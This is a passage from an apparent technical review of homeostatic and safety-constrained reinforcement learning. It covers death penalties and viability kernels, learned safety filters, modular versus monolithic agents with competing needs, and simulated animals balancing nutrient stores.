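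The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite with a small thruster, which failed if it crashed or drifted out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. They then rewarded the satellite for being at roughly the right height, whatever its speed. It could now earn rewards even when it was bound to crash or drift away, and the penalty had to rise to 111. When they instead penalised high speeds and use of the thruster, some safe states became unattractive, and the required penalty was at least 136.

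Rewards based on drive can have the same problem. They are often negative in safe states, because energy and water fall at nearly every step, so a small penalty for death may not be enough.

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the proof holds only for exact value functions, not for neural network approximations of them. A very large penalty can also make learning unstable or discourage exploration. If random events mean that no policy is completely safe, Massiani and colleagues expect the agent to behave worse under penalties than under a limit on risk.

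### Keeping options open

An agent that follows the edge of the viability kernel is safe only if nothing goes wrong. Heim and colleagues measure how precarious a state is by counting the actions that keep the agent in the kernel. In the food-and-water world, an agent one step from the food with both stores full can safely move either way or stand still. In the same position with 6 units of energy and 5 of water, it has only one safe action.

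Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that *entropy regularisation*, a common learning technique, tends to steer agents away from states near a limit. The technique, normally used to encourage exploration, adds a bonus for unpredictability, so an agent that could take several actions gets a larger bonus than one forced into a single action. The *temperature*, α, sets the size of the bonus. States near a limit offer fewer safe actions and therefore a smaller bonus, so the agent learns to keep some distance from them.

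An entropy bonus weakens the guarantee that penalties can offer. An agent trained with one gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. A large enough penalty can reduce the probability of fatal actions as far as the designer likes. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action in each safe state is also safe, and the designer can have the trained agent always take that action. A higher temperature requires a higher penalty because it gives the entropy bonus more weight.

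To test how well this worked, Massiani and colleagues trained simulated agents without noise, then tested them with random noise added to their actions. In one task, an agent had to keep a pendulum within 90 degrees of upright, but the reward encouraged it to tilt the pendulum towards 40 degrees, further than the motor could hold it. The motor's control signal ranged from −2 to 2. With noise of up to 0.8 in either direction, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 stayed within the limit in 45 per cent of episodes, while those trained at 0.5 did so in every episode. With noise of up to 1.6, the figures were 0 and 92 per cent. Each figure is an average over 25 training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

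The results were less consistent for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a control signal between −1 and 1. With noise of up to 0.5, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the share of episodes without a fall from 31 to 92 per cent. But at a temperature of 1, the robot avoided falling in only 89 per cent of episodes even without noise. Some of the robots trained at high temperatures stood still, which prevented falls but failed the task of moving forward.

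### Learning safety filters

Dyna-SAuR, a method from Eisele and colleagues, learns a safety filter without being given the system's equations of motion. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict what each action will do, and disagreement between their predictions indicates a lack of data. The filter then trains inside this learned model, where failures do no harm. It gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it keeps the simulated agent away from failure and uncertain predictions, and a large penalty when it doesn't. As the real agent collects more data, the ensemble becomes more certain and the filter can permit more actions.

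Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated systems. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near its physical limits. The other was Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 action variables. They compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a learned penalty for failures; DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting directly with the system; and Infoprop-Dyna, which learns a model but has no protection against failure. They trained each method ten times.

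Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with every other method. On the cart, it failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the two safety methods. On Walker, it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. Infoprop-Dyna earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. Dyna-SAuR soon stopped improving on Walker, which Eisele and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of expanding the well-predicted area in so many dimensions. They started counting failures only after collecting the initial data, so the totals exclude any earlier failures.

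Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, learns entirely from existing recordings. It applies the elimination procedure with a neural network in place of a complete list of states. In each round, the network learns to recognise states that were followed by a safe step into the set left by the previous round. A wrongly removed state can never return, and its loss may cause the method to remove its neighbours too. MoViL therefore protects any recorded state that was followed by enough safe steps to belong in the set. It keeps any other state only if it estimates that at least 10 per cent of the recorded behaviour there continued safely.

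Wang and Zhang first tested MoViL on a car that moves at constant speed, can turn only so sharply, and has to avoid a round obstacle. If the car is facing the obstacle and too close to turn in time, it will crash whatever it does. They compared the learned kernel with one computed numerically on a fine grid. FISOR learned from the same 200,000 recorded steps as MoViL, while FVI was given the equations of motion.

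| Method | Overlap with the computed kernel | Doomed states judged safe | Safe states judged doomed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

For an agent with a lethal limit, judging a doomed state to be safe can be fatal, while the opposite error may waste an opportunity. The overlap score counts both errors equally. FISOR had the lowest overlap, but it was the only method that never judged a doomed state to be safe in this test.

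Wang and Zhang then ran MoViL on 17 simulated tasks, eight with robots running or circling within boundaries and nine with driving in traffic. MoViL's filter checked the actions of a policy trained to imitate the best low-cost recordings. If an action failed the check, MoViL chose the one with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates, though it might still be unsafe. Under the benchmark, a policy counted as safe if its average cost was no more than 10 per episode. MoViL's average cost was 0.04 of that limit on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks. GSCO, one of the strongest of the six alternatives, averaged 0.07 and 0.15, and earned less reward on both sets.

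Some methods scored higher on reward than MoViL but exceeded the cost limit. CDT, for example, scored 0.73 on the robot tasks compared with MoViL's 0.56, but its average cost was 1.41 times the limit. MoViL's costs were small but not zero, averaging 0.4 units per episode on those tasks. That is a good result for an agent that can cross a boundary and recover, but it would not be if each unit of cost were a death.

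### External hazards and internal stores

The hazards in these experiments were falls, collisions, excessive speed, and leaving a track or permitted area. None of the agents had a store of energy or water that ran down, let alone several that they had to refill in different places. The mathematics of viability covers both external hazards and depleted stores, if the state includes the stores. But success in avoiding external hazards is weak evidence that an agent can manage competing needs.

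An agent can often avoid external hazards by doing less. The hopping robots that stood still were safe from falling, and a pendulum held upright is safer than one that leans. But in the food-and-water world, an agent that stands still away from both sources will run out of both stores, and one that stays beside the food will die of thirst. A learned filter that responded to danger by stopping the agent would therefore kill it. The filter would have to make the agent leave one source in time to reach the other, perhaps while both stores still looked fairly full.

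Extra needs also make the kernel harder to compute. The food-and-water world has 605 combinations of position and stores before the refilling rule excludes any. With six stores it would have nearly 9 million. If each resource were in a different place, an agent might also have to consider 720 orders in which to visit them. Wang and Zhang's reference grid for the car had about 331,000 points for three variables. A grid with ten levels for each of Walker's 17 state variables would have 10¹⁷ points.

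Neural networks avoid listing every state, but they still need evidence to learn what leads to failure. In Heim and colleagues' proposed method, the agent starts with an optimistic estimate of which actions are safe and corrects it when it fails. To fail less often, it chooses actions using a more cautious estimate, and among those that look safe enough, it tries the one it is least certain about. After a failure, it restarts from a state it believes to be safe. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for systems in which failures are "costly but not critical".

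An agent that can die only once can't learn about starvation this way. Recordings don't remove the problem, because they must include another agent's failures. If MoViL's data contained no violations, every recorded state would count as safe in every round, and the network would have no examples of danger. Dyna-SAuR can practise failing in its learned model, but its designers still have to specify which states count as failure.

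For internal needs, a designer can usually specify the limits, so the agent doesn't have to cross a lethal limit to find it. The voltage at which a robot shuts down is easy to measure, and so is the temperature at which its motor is damaged. The agent still has to learn how quickly each store falls and how long each journey takes, but it can do that while its stores are well above their limits.

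## Is it better to have one learner, or one for each need?

A designer who keeps a separate reward for each need still has to decide how many learners to train on them. A *monolithic agent* has one learner, which receives a single reward combining all needs. A *modular agent* has a separate learner, or module, for each need. For example, a food module learns Q-values only from changes in energy, and a water module only from changes in water. Because the modules share one body, an arbitration rule determines which action to take when they favour different ones.

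Splitting up the learning can make it much easier. In the food-and-water world, an agent with a single learner has to learn about up to 605 combinations of position, energy and water. A food module that senses only position and energy has 55 to learn about, and a water module has another 55. The advantage increases with the number of needs. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* points out that the burden on a single learner grows exponentially with the number of variables it tracks.

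### Three ways to choose an action

Suppose an agent can go to the food, to the water, or to a spot that has a little of each. Its modules have learned these Q-values:

| Action | Food module | Water module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the water | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Go to the mixed spot | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Under the strongest-bid rule, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in any single module. The food module's highest Q-value is 10 and the water module's is 8, so the agent goes to the food. If the agent instead adds the modules' Q-values for each action, it goes to the mixed spot, which is neither module's best action.

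*W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) gives control to the module that would lose the most if another module's action were taken. The food module would lose 5 if the agent went to the water, because it estimates a value of 10 for going to the food and 5 for going to the water. The water module would lose 8 if the agent went to the food. The agent therefore goes to the water, so each of the three rules leads to a different action.

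A module can learn its potential loss, W, from experience. Whenever another module controls the action, it moves its estimate of W towards

Q(s, own choice) − [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The first term is the value the module predicted for its own choice. The bracketed term is an estimate, based on the reward r and the new state s′, of the value it will get after the other module's choice. The module can therefore learn W even if it has no Q-value for the other module's action. The module in control does not update its W. Its measured loss would be zero, so updating would lower its W until another module took over, and control would keep switching between modules.

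The strongest-bid rule doesn't account for how little the winner might lose by a detour, and W-learning can't select a compromise that no module proposed. Adding the values can let several minor interests outweigh an urgent one. If three modules each gain 3 from staying put and the water module gains 8 from leaving, the agent stays, even if it will soon be too late to reach water.

None of the rules makes an agent persist with its choice, so all three can lead to dithering. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* describes a remedy in which each need has a group of simulated neurons that sustains its own activity and suppresses the other groups.

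### The action-selection problem

Researchers who built simulated animals called this the action-selection problem, and at first they mostly solved it by hand. In 1989 Pattie Maes listed the requirements for a good solution, two of which conflict. An agent should favour actions that serve several goals at once, but it should also stick with one goal until it has finished. In 1993 Toby Tyrrell surveyed models from the study of animal behaviour and described how hard it was to turn them into working programs.

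Lola Cañamero's work in the 1990s led to agents in which internal needs determine motivations and motivations select behaviours. *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents* uses this three-layer design for agents with an energy need and a social need. It calls the task a two-resource problem, a standard minimal test of action selection.

In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) complained that such systems required extensive tuning and proposed using Q-learning to set the numbers instead. He simulated a house robot that had to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its charger. He scored each method on all these goals over 20,000 steps in 30 randomly arranged houses.

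| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Monolithic Q-learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with a strict order of goals | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each module sensing only its own part of the world | 13.4 |
| Modules with a learned switch between them | 13.6 |
| W-learning, using the full state to learn the losses | 14.9 |
| Strongest bid | 15.3 |
| Most to lose, calculated directly from Q-values | 18.2 |

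Humphrys did not test adding the Q-values. He was surprised that the strongest-bid rule did so well, because it serves only one module at a time. His explanation was that when two goals lay in roughly the same direction, both modules gave similar values to the same moves, so the rule rarely missed a small detour.

The large gap between the modular and monolithic agents is weaker evidence than it looks. A complete table for the monolithic learner would have needed 10.8 million Q-values, too many for Humphrys's computer, so he used small neural networks with ten hidden units each. The eight modules used tables with a total of only 1,440 values. For the strongest-bid and most-to-lose rules, he also used a genetic algorithm to find the reward sizes that gave the best overall score. Those sizes determine which modules win, so the genetic algorithm set the priorities between goals.

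The robot also had no battery level to sense. It received a reward for reaching its charger whether or not it needed to recharge, so the experiment tested competing goals more than competing needs. Humphrys says he once designed an overall reward for which the best policy was to jump on and off the charger non-stop.

### Why adding separately learned values can fail

Ordinary Q-learning values an action by assuming that the learner will choose the best action at every later step. This assumption may not hold for a module in a shared body, because another module may have more influence over the next action. If every module's Q-values depend on this assumption, their sum describes a future that may be impossible.

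Suppose an agent stands between two one-way doors, with food behind one and water behind the other. The food and the water are each worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent may also wait. The food module and the water module each give waiting a value of 0.9, calculated as if the agent will go through that module's door at the next step. The values add up to 1.8 for waiting but only 1 for either door, so an agent that picks the action with the highest total waits forever and gets nothing.

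*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls such a state an attractor. If the food is worth r₁, the water is worth r₂ and the discount factor is γ, the agent waits forever when γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. With equal rewards, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5. The trap depends on the doors closing behind the agent. If it could eat, step back and then go through the other door, fetching the food first would score 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, slightly more than waiting.

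Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that adding the values from separate Q-learners leads to suboptimal behaviour for the agent as a whole. Their remedy was to train each module with *Sarsa*, a method that uses the next action the agent really takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the module's own reward, and a′ is the action that the whole agent takes next. The only change from Q-learning is that Q(s′, a′) replaces the maximum over all actions. In the door example, each step of waiting is followed by more waiting, so both modules lower the value they give to waiting. With α = 1, the total of these two values falls from 1.8 to 0.96 after six updates, and the agent then goes through a door.

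Other researchers have used both approaches with neural networks. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), each module learns as if it controlled every later action, and the agent adds the results. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) contrasts this with a later method, RD², in which each module learns as if the agent will next take the action with the highest total. This corrects the first method's error, and the modules can still learn about actions the agent didn't take.

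The correction also limits what a modular agent can gain. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that if all the modules evaluate the same policy and the overall reward is a weighted sum of their rewards, the overall Q-value is the same weighted sum of their Q-values. A modular agent therefore makes the same choices as a monolithic one if both have correct values, so any advantage has to come from learning faster or coping better with change. The proof doesn't cover Keramati and Gutkin's drive when the exponent m is greater than 1, because the root prevents the reward from splitting into a sum.

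The correction can also reduce the saving from smaller modules. A food module can ignore thirst if it assumes that it controls every later action, but not if it predicts what the whole agent will do, because a thirsty agent may walk away from the food. In the food-and-water world, an exact food module would again need to track position, energy and water. Russell and Zimdars claim only that modules can use much smaller sets of states "in some cases".

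Separate values do make an agent's choices easier to explain, as with the robot that broke a vase. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues look for the smallest set of reward types that explains why an agent preferred one action to another. In the earlier table, the agent prefers the mixed spot to the food because it gains 6 for water and loses only 2 for food. A designer can get this benefit without a full set of independent modules. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) trains a single robot policy with a separate value function for each part of the reward.

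### Four needs in one grid world

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on needs that grow as internal stores run down. The grid world had four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square ten steps wide. The agent had one store for each resource, with a set point of 5, and started in the centre with all four stores at 0.5. At every step, each store fell by 0.004 and rose by the amount of its resource at the agent's new location. Resources never ran out.

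The agent sensed its four stores and the resource levels in the three-by-three patch of squares around it, so at the start it could detect almost nothing. It learned over a single life of 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues gave the monolithic agent one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. The modular agent had four smaller ones, each trained on a reward for a different need, and added their Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the same inputs. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.5, the value that worked best for the monolithic agent.

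Both designs could regulate the four stores, although the monolithic agent, which reached a range of set points by the end of its life, tended to stay slightly below them. The designs differed most clearly in how much random exploration they required. Dulberg and colleagues started with entirely random actions and reduced the proportion to 1 per cent over periods ranging from 1 to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did equally well with any period. Even with a one-step period, the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents.

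The preprint suggests that conflict between modules makes the agent explore. When the food module has the most influence, it takes the agent to places the water module would not have chosen, and the water module learns from what the agent finds there. This is plausible, but the preprint presents it as a hypothesis and doesn't isolate it from other effects of using four networks.

Dulberg and colleagues also tested how the agents responded to a sudden change. After 15,000 steps, they fixed one store at 20, a level the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three stores near their set points, while the monolithic agent let them drift and did not clearly recover. They ran this test with 50 trained agents.

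The reward formulas offer another explanation for this result. The monolithic agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four deviations. With only one deviation per module, the same formula reduces to the square of that deviation. Suppose one store moves from 2 units below its set point to 1 unit below, and the other free stores are at their set points. Before the change, both designs give a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. Once the fourth store is stuck 15 units above its set point, the monolithic reward for the same improvement is

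√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.033

The module still receives a reward of 3. The monolithic agent therefore learned from a reward about 90 times smaller, which would make the other stores harder to regulate even if its architecture were ideal. A fairer baseline would have been one network trained on the sum of the modules' rewards. The reward formulas explain less of the difference in exploration, because at the start, when all four deviations are equal, the monolithic reward for a small improvement is about half the modular one.

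The world also suited adding Q-values. All four needs had the same set point, starting level and rate of depletion, so the agent never had to give one need a standing priority over another. The choice of units matters here, as it does for drive. Halving the unit for water would have made the water module's rewards four times as large. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) want designers to be able to write modules separately and then combine them, but those modules would need a common scale before an agent could sensibly add their values.

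The modules were ordinary Q-learners, so Russell and Zimdars's objection also applies to them. The problem they identified probably did little harm here. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps after the next one counts for less than a thousandth as much, so mistaken assumptions about distant actions hardly matter. A full store would also have lasted 1,250 steps, and the agent could return to any resource after leaving it. A task where the agent has to plan a long trip before a store runs out would be a harder test.

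The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a wider variety of environments. In these, modular agents also coped better with changing environments and maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes these advantages to exploration and to more efficient representations in the separate networks. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the modular design improves efficiency in complex environments.

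Later work has not settled how much of the advantage comes from modularity itself. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) returns to a monolithic agent for the two-resource problem. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* gave its non-modular agents ten times as much training as before, and they still did worse than modular agents on unfamiliar tasks. Comparing one learner with one for each need requires a similarly generous baseline, but the modules in this study divided up a navigation task and did not represent needs.

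### Changing priorities without relearning

Separate values are particularly useful when an agent's needs change suddenly. In one experiment, rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with extremely salty water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the lever for salty water, before tasting any in their new state.

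Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this with a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and combines them according to the animal's current needs:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

V₁(x) is the discounted amount of food the animal can expect from situation x, V₂(x) is the corresponding amount of water, and the weights m₁ and m₂ reflect its present hunger and thirst. The animal updates each value using its own prediction error:

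δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

Here x′ is the situation the animal actually reaches next, so the values don't assume that one need will control every later action.

Suppose an agent has learned the values of two places. The table uses weights of 1 for food and 0.2 for water when the agent is hungry, and the reverse when it is thirsty.

| Place | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
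|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

When the agent becomes thirsty, it can switch from A to B at once. An agent that had stored only the totals it learned while hungry would keep going to A. If each visit corrected a tenth of the error in A's value, that value would take 20 visits to fall below B's old value.

A monolithic agent that senses its stores, like the one in Dulberg's experiment, could also switch at once without relearning if it had enough experience of both hunger and thirst. Reward Bases has the advantage when the combination of needs is new. Multiplying stored Q-values by the change in drive, as Keramati and Gutkin suggest for habits, would not help here because it raises the values of A and B by the same factor.

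Millidge and colleagues illustrated their method in a six-by-six grid with three types of reward. The agent explored at random for 1,000 steps. With equal weights, its combined values matched those of an ordinary learner trained on the total reward. When they halved one reward's weight and set another's to zero, the agent could calculate the new values immediately.

An older solution, the *successor representation*, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state, starting from any given state. For this grid, it would need 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while Reward Bases needs 3 × 36 = 108. The successor representation can handle a new reward in any square, but Reward Bases can handle only new combinations of the rewards it has already learned about.

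Millidge and colleagues looked for separate reward signals in the brain by reanalysing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. If every neuron had signalled the same overall value, their responses to the largest amounts of juice and banana should have been positively correlated, but the correlation was close to zero. In seven neurons, the effect of value depended significantly on the type of reward. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two signals, so the results don't support a strict division into one group of neurons for each need. The researchers call this test preliminary.

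To reproduce animals' preference for food sources they first encountered when hungry, Millidge and colleagues multiply each prediction error by the current need. This makes the model more realistic, but an agent using this rule would learn little about water until it became thirsty, so it would know less when it needed to drink.

Even in its original form, Reward Bases gives exact values only for the policy the agent followed while learning. If the agent explored at random, the new totals are what it would earn by continuing to explore at random under the new weights, and another policy could earn more. The calculation also doesn't account for how the agent's actions will change the weights, and neither does switching between policies learned in advance.

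## What have learning agents done in simulated bodies and robots?

An agent in a grid world can reach food by repeating a single action, such as "move left", but an agent with a body may first have to learn to walk while its stores run down. Researchers began with agents that chose between ready-made behaviours, such as eating and resting, and later had agents control individual joints. In most of these experiments, the designer's choice of reward largely determined which needs took priority before learning began.

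### Choosing between ready-made behaviours

*Hedonic Value* (Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, 2013) simulated an agent with three internal variables: nutrition, stamina and restlessness. It stopped working if nutrition or stamina left its permitted range, but restlessness had no lethal limit. The agent wandered until it met an object, then chose to eat, to rest or to interact with it. It sensed its three drives and which behaviours the object allowed.

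The agent learned by an *actor-critic* method, in which one part (the actor) chooses behaviours and another (the critic) estimates how good each state is. The critic's prediction errors adjust both parts. The agent made 20 per cent of its choices at random, to explore.

When only one need is unmet, the reward is proportional to the reduction in that need divided by the need that remains. Reducing hunger from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.125, and reducing it from 0.3 to 0.2 gives 0.5, before multiplication by a constant. This is the opposite of Keramati and Gutkin's condition that food should be more rewarding to a hungrier agent. Cos and colleagues expected their reward to favour whatever took the agent away from a lethal limit fastest, but the formula gives the largest rewards for the last steps towards the set point.

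The formula does favour the larger of two needs. If an agent has a hunger of 0.9 and a fatigue of 0.5, reducing hunger by 0.1 earns a reward of about 0.09, while reducing fatigue by 0.1 earns about 0.04.

Cos and colleagues ran 20 simulations in each of three environments. In the ideal one, every object allowed every behaviour. In the abundant one, half the objects allowed eating and the other half resting, and the agent met an object every three or four steps. In the scarce one, each object allowed only one behaviour, and the agent met one about every ten steps. After training, the agent needed an average of 11 behaviours, the fewest possible, to get from a random internal state to its comfort zone in the ideal environment. It needed 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one.

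The reward encouraged the agent to serve its largest drive first. In the ideal environment, the trained agent chose the behaviour that did so 72 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent at the start. Cos and colleagues suggest that random exploration may explain the other 28 per cent. It can explain only about 13 of those 28 percentage points, because a random choice among three behaviours still picks the most urgent one a third of the time.

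The constant in the reward depends on how often the agent meets objects, which was meant to make the agent's priorities suit its environment. But the constant is the same for all three behaviours, so it can't change which policy is best in a given environment.

### From behaviours to joints

Yoshida (2018) derived an internal reward from the problem of surviving as long as possible. Agents trained on this single reward learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables, including in environments they had to perceive visually. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) observed that most work on homeostatic reinforcement learning had been small in scale, and aimed to extend it to rich sensory input and continuous control of movement.

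The form of the reward matters in such tasks. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several rewards in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* and found that the reduction in drive worked best. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, the same research showed that rewarding an agent only for capturing food did not produce homeostasis. Both results fit the theory behind drive-based rewards.

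The most detailed of these experiments is by Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. They simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints in a walled arena containing ten red and ten blue food balls. The animal had a red and a blue nutrient store, each with a set point of 0. Each store fell by 0.00015 per time step of a twentieth of a second, and eating a ball of the matching colour raised it by 0.1. The animal died if either store fell below −1 or rose above 1, so it could die from eating too much as well as too little. Starting from its set points, it would starve in about five and a half minutes without food.

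A neural network received 69 inputs and set the turning force at each joint. Two inputs were the levels of the nutrient stores, 27 described the animal's own posture and movement, and 40 gave the distance to the nearest food of each colour in different directions. Drive was the sum of the two squared deviations, the same form as Sibly and McFarland's cost function.

The reward also included small penalties for tilting the body and using the motors. These penalties didn't depend on the animal's nutrient stores, so its movements can't be attributed to homeostasis alone.

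The animal learned with PPO over 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps each, for a total of at most 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated time.

### Which nutrient gives way?

Yoshida and colleagues then turned learning off and changed the food. In each test, every ball now contained the same mixture of the two nutrients, whatever its colour. The red nutrient's share ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across tests. The animal could no longer correct one shortage without also consuming the other nutrient, so it had to accept too much of one, too little of the other, or both.

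Biologists use the same kind of test on real animals and have described three *rules of compromise*. Suppose an animal ideally eats 10 units of each nutrient, but its only food contains two units of red for every unit of blue. The table shows how much it would eat under each rule, and under a weighted version of the first.

| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near the ideal point as possible | 12 | 6 |
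| Equal distance: make the excess equal to the shortage | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| No interaction: meet the target for blue and ignore red | 20 | 10 |
| Closest distance, with blue weighted 16 times as much | 18 | 9 |

The simulated animals approximately reproduced all three rules, but their metabolism, rather than learning, determined which one they followed. Yoshida and colleagues changed the metabolism each time and kept the reward the same. In the closest-distance case, the stores were independent, so minimising a sum of squares led directly to the rule. In the equal-distance case, the body converted any excess of one nutrient into the other, so the animal could meet both needs by eating the right total. In the no-interaction case, the body kept the red store constant whatever the animal ate. The animals learned to walk, find food and stop eating in time.

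When the food was altered so that the balls contained mostly red nutrient, animals with independent stores ate more red than the rule predicts. Yoshida and colleagues think that animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to in training, although these balls now contained little blue nutrient. Animals that kept learning after training might have corrected this mistake.

In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the stores independent and raised the weight of blue in the drive from 1 to 16 times that of red. As this weight increased, the animals regulated blue more closely and red less closely, and their behaviour moved from the closest-distance rule towards no interaction. A designer could use such weights to set an agent's long-term priorities quite predictably.

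An agent can also die because of how its stores are weighted, since the weights don't change its lethal limits. Suppose an agent starts at both set points and lives for the 8,000 steps of the test on food that is 80 per cent red. Each store falls by 1.2 over the test, and each ball adds 0.08 to red and 0.02 to blue. The agent can finish alive if it eats from 10 to 27 balls. With equal weights, its final drive is lowest after about 18 balls, which is safe. With blue weighted 16 times as much, its final drive is lowest after about 37 balls, but red would pass its upper limit long before then. Many agents did die on some of the foods. Yoshida and colleagues averaged only the conditions in which about half or more of the 20 runs survived, so the published curves leave out the cases in which the compromise failed most badly.

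### Learning how the body works

The agents in Keramati and Gutkin's theory act at regular steps, and their internal state stays the same if they do nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, extended the theory to an agent whose stores run down continuously. The reward at each moment is the rate at which drive is falling. Writing D₀ for the initial drive and J for the discounted total of all future drive, they showed that

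total discounted reward = D₀ − |ln γ| × J

This has the same form as the result for separate time steps, with |ln γ| in place of 1 − γ, so maximising reward still means minimising future drive. The two factors are nearly equal when γ is close to 1.

Q-learning works poorly with very short time steps because each action changes so little that good and bad actions have almost the same Q-value. Laurencon and colleagues instead trained two neural networks, one to predict how each action would change the agent's body and surroundings, and the other to estimate J. The agent usually chose the best action according to these networks and sometimes acted at random. It had to learn how its body worked, but the designers gave it the drive function.

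Laurencon and colleagues trained an agent in a two-dimensional space with four resources at fixed places, each in unlimited supply. It could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Moving built up muscle fatigue, which eventually prevented running and then walking, and after too long without sleep the agent could only sleep. After training, the researchers mapped the estimated J across the space for an agent that lacked one resource and had enough of the other three. J was lowest near the missing resource, so the agent had learned which places were good for which need. The maps cover only one shortage at a time, so they don't show what the agent would do when two needs conflicted.

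The 2024 continuous-time agent from the same line of research had two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and started with very little of either. Both stores fell below zero while it explored, but this did not kill it. After about 3,000 steps, neither store fell below 1 again, and in runs of up to 14,000 steps both settled near their set points. By then the agent was walking back and forth between the two resources, taking much the same path each time.

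The agent learned only its route and timing on its own, although *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* presents it as learning the priority of its drives. The drive was the ordinary distance from the set points, which gives equal weight to equal deviations in the two resources. Fatigue was not part of the drive, so it mattered to the agent only because it got in the way of eating. Neither continuous-time study compared its agent with a simple alternative, such as a program that always walks to the resource in shorter supply.

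### Adapting without further training

The animals that kept collecting blue balls could not discover that the food had changed. One remedy is *meta-learning*, in which training produces an agent that can adapt to a new situation within one life without changing its neural network's weights. The network needs a memory that carries information from one step to the next. It usually also receives its last action and reward as inputs, so that it can detect which actions have led to reward.

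An agent that senses its internal stores may not need the reward as a separate input, because it can infer the reward from changes in those stores. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) tested this idea on an agent with a single energy store. At each step the agent could rest or try one of three places, only one of which held food. That place yielded food 90 per cent of the time, and the food had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 from each meal. It died if its energy went more than 1 unit above or below its set point, and it could live for at most 2,000 steps.

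An agent that tried a random place at every step would not survive in this world, because it would gain 0.036 units per step on average and lose 0.05. The agent also can't keep trying the same place, because the food moves about 20 times in a full life. Even an agent that always knew where the food was would have to rest regularly, or it would die of excess within about 20 steps.

Yoshida trained the networks with PPO and tested them with their weights fixed, averaging over 20 runs. The agents that sensed their energy and remembered their last action followed the food as it moved, and survived much longer than agents that sensed only their energy. An agent with no record of its actions could tell that it had eaten but not where. Agents that received the last four energy readings did better than agents that received one, probably because the reward depends on the difference between two readings.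 A conventional meta-learning agent, which received the reward directly, learned fastest.

The experiment supports the claim that internally defined rewards can produce meta-learning, at least for the kind of change the agent met in training. It doesn't show that an agent can adapt its priorities, because this agent had only one need.

### Agents with coupled needs

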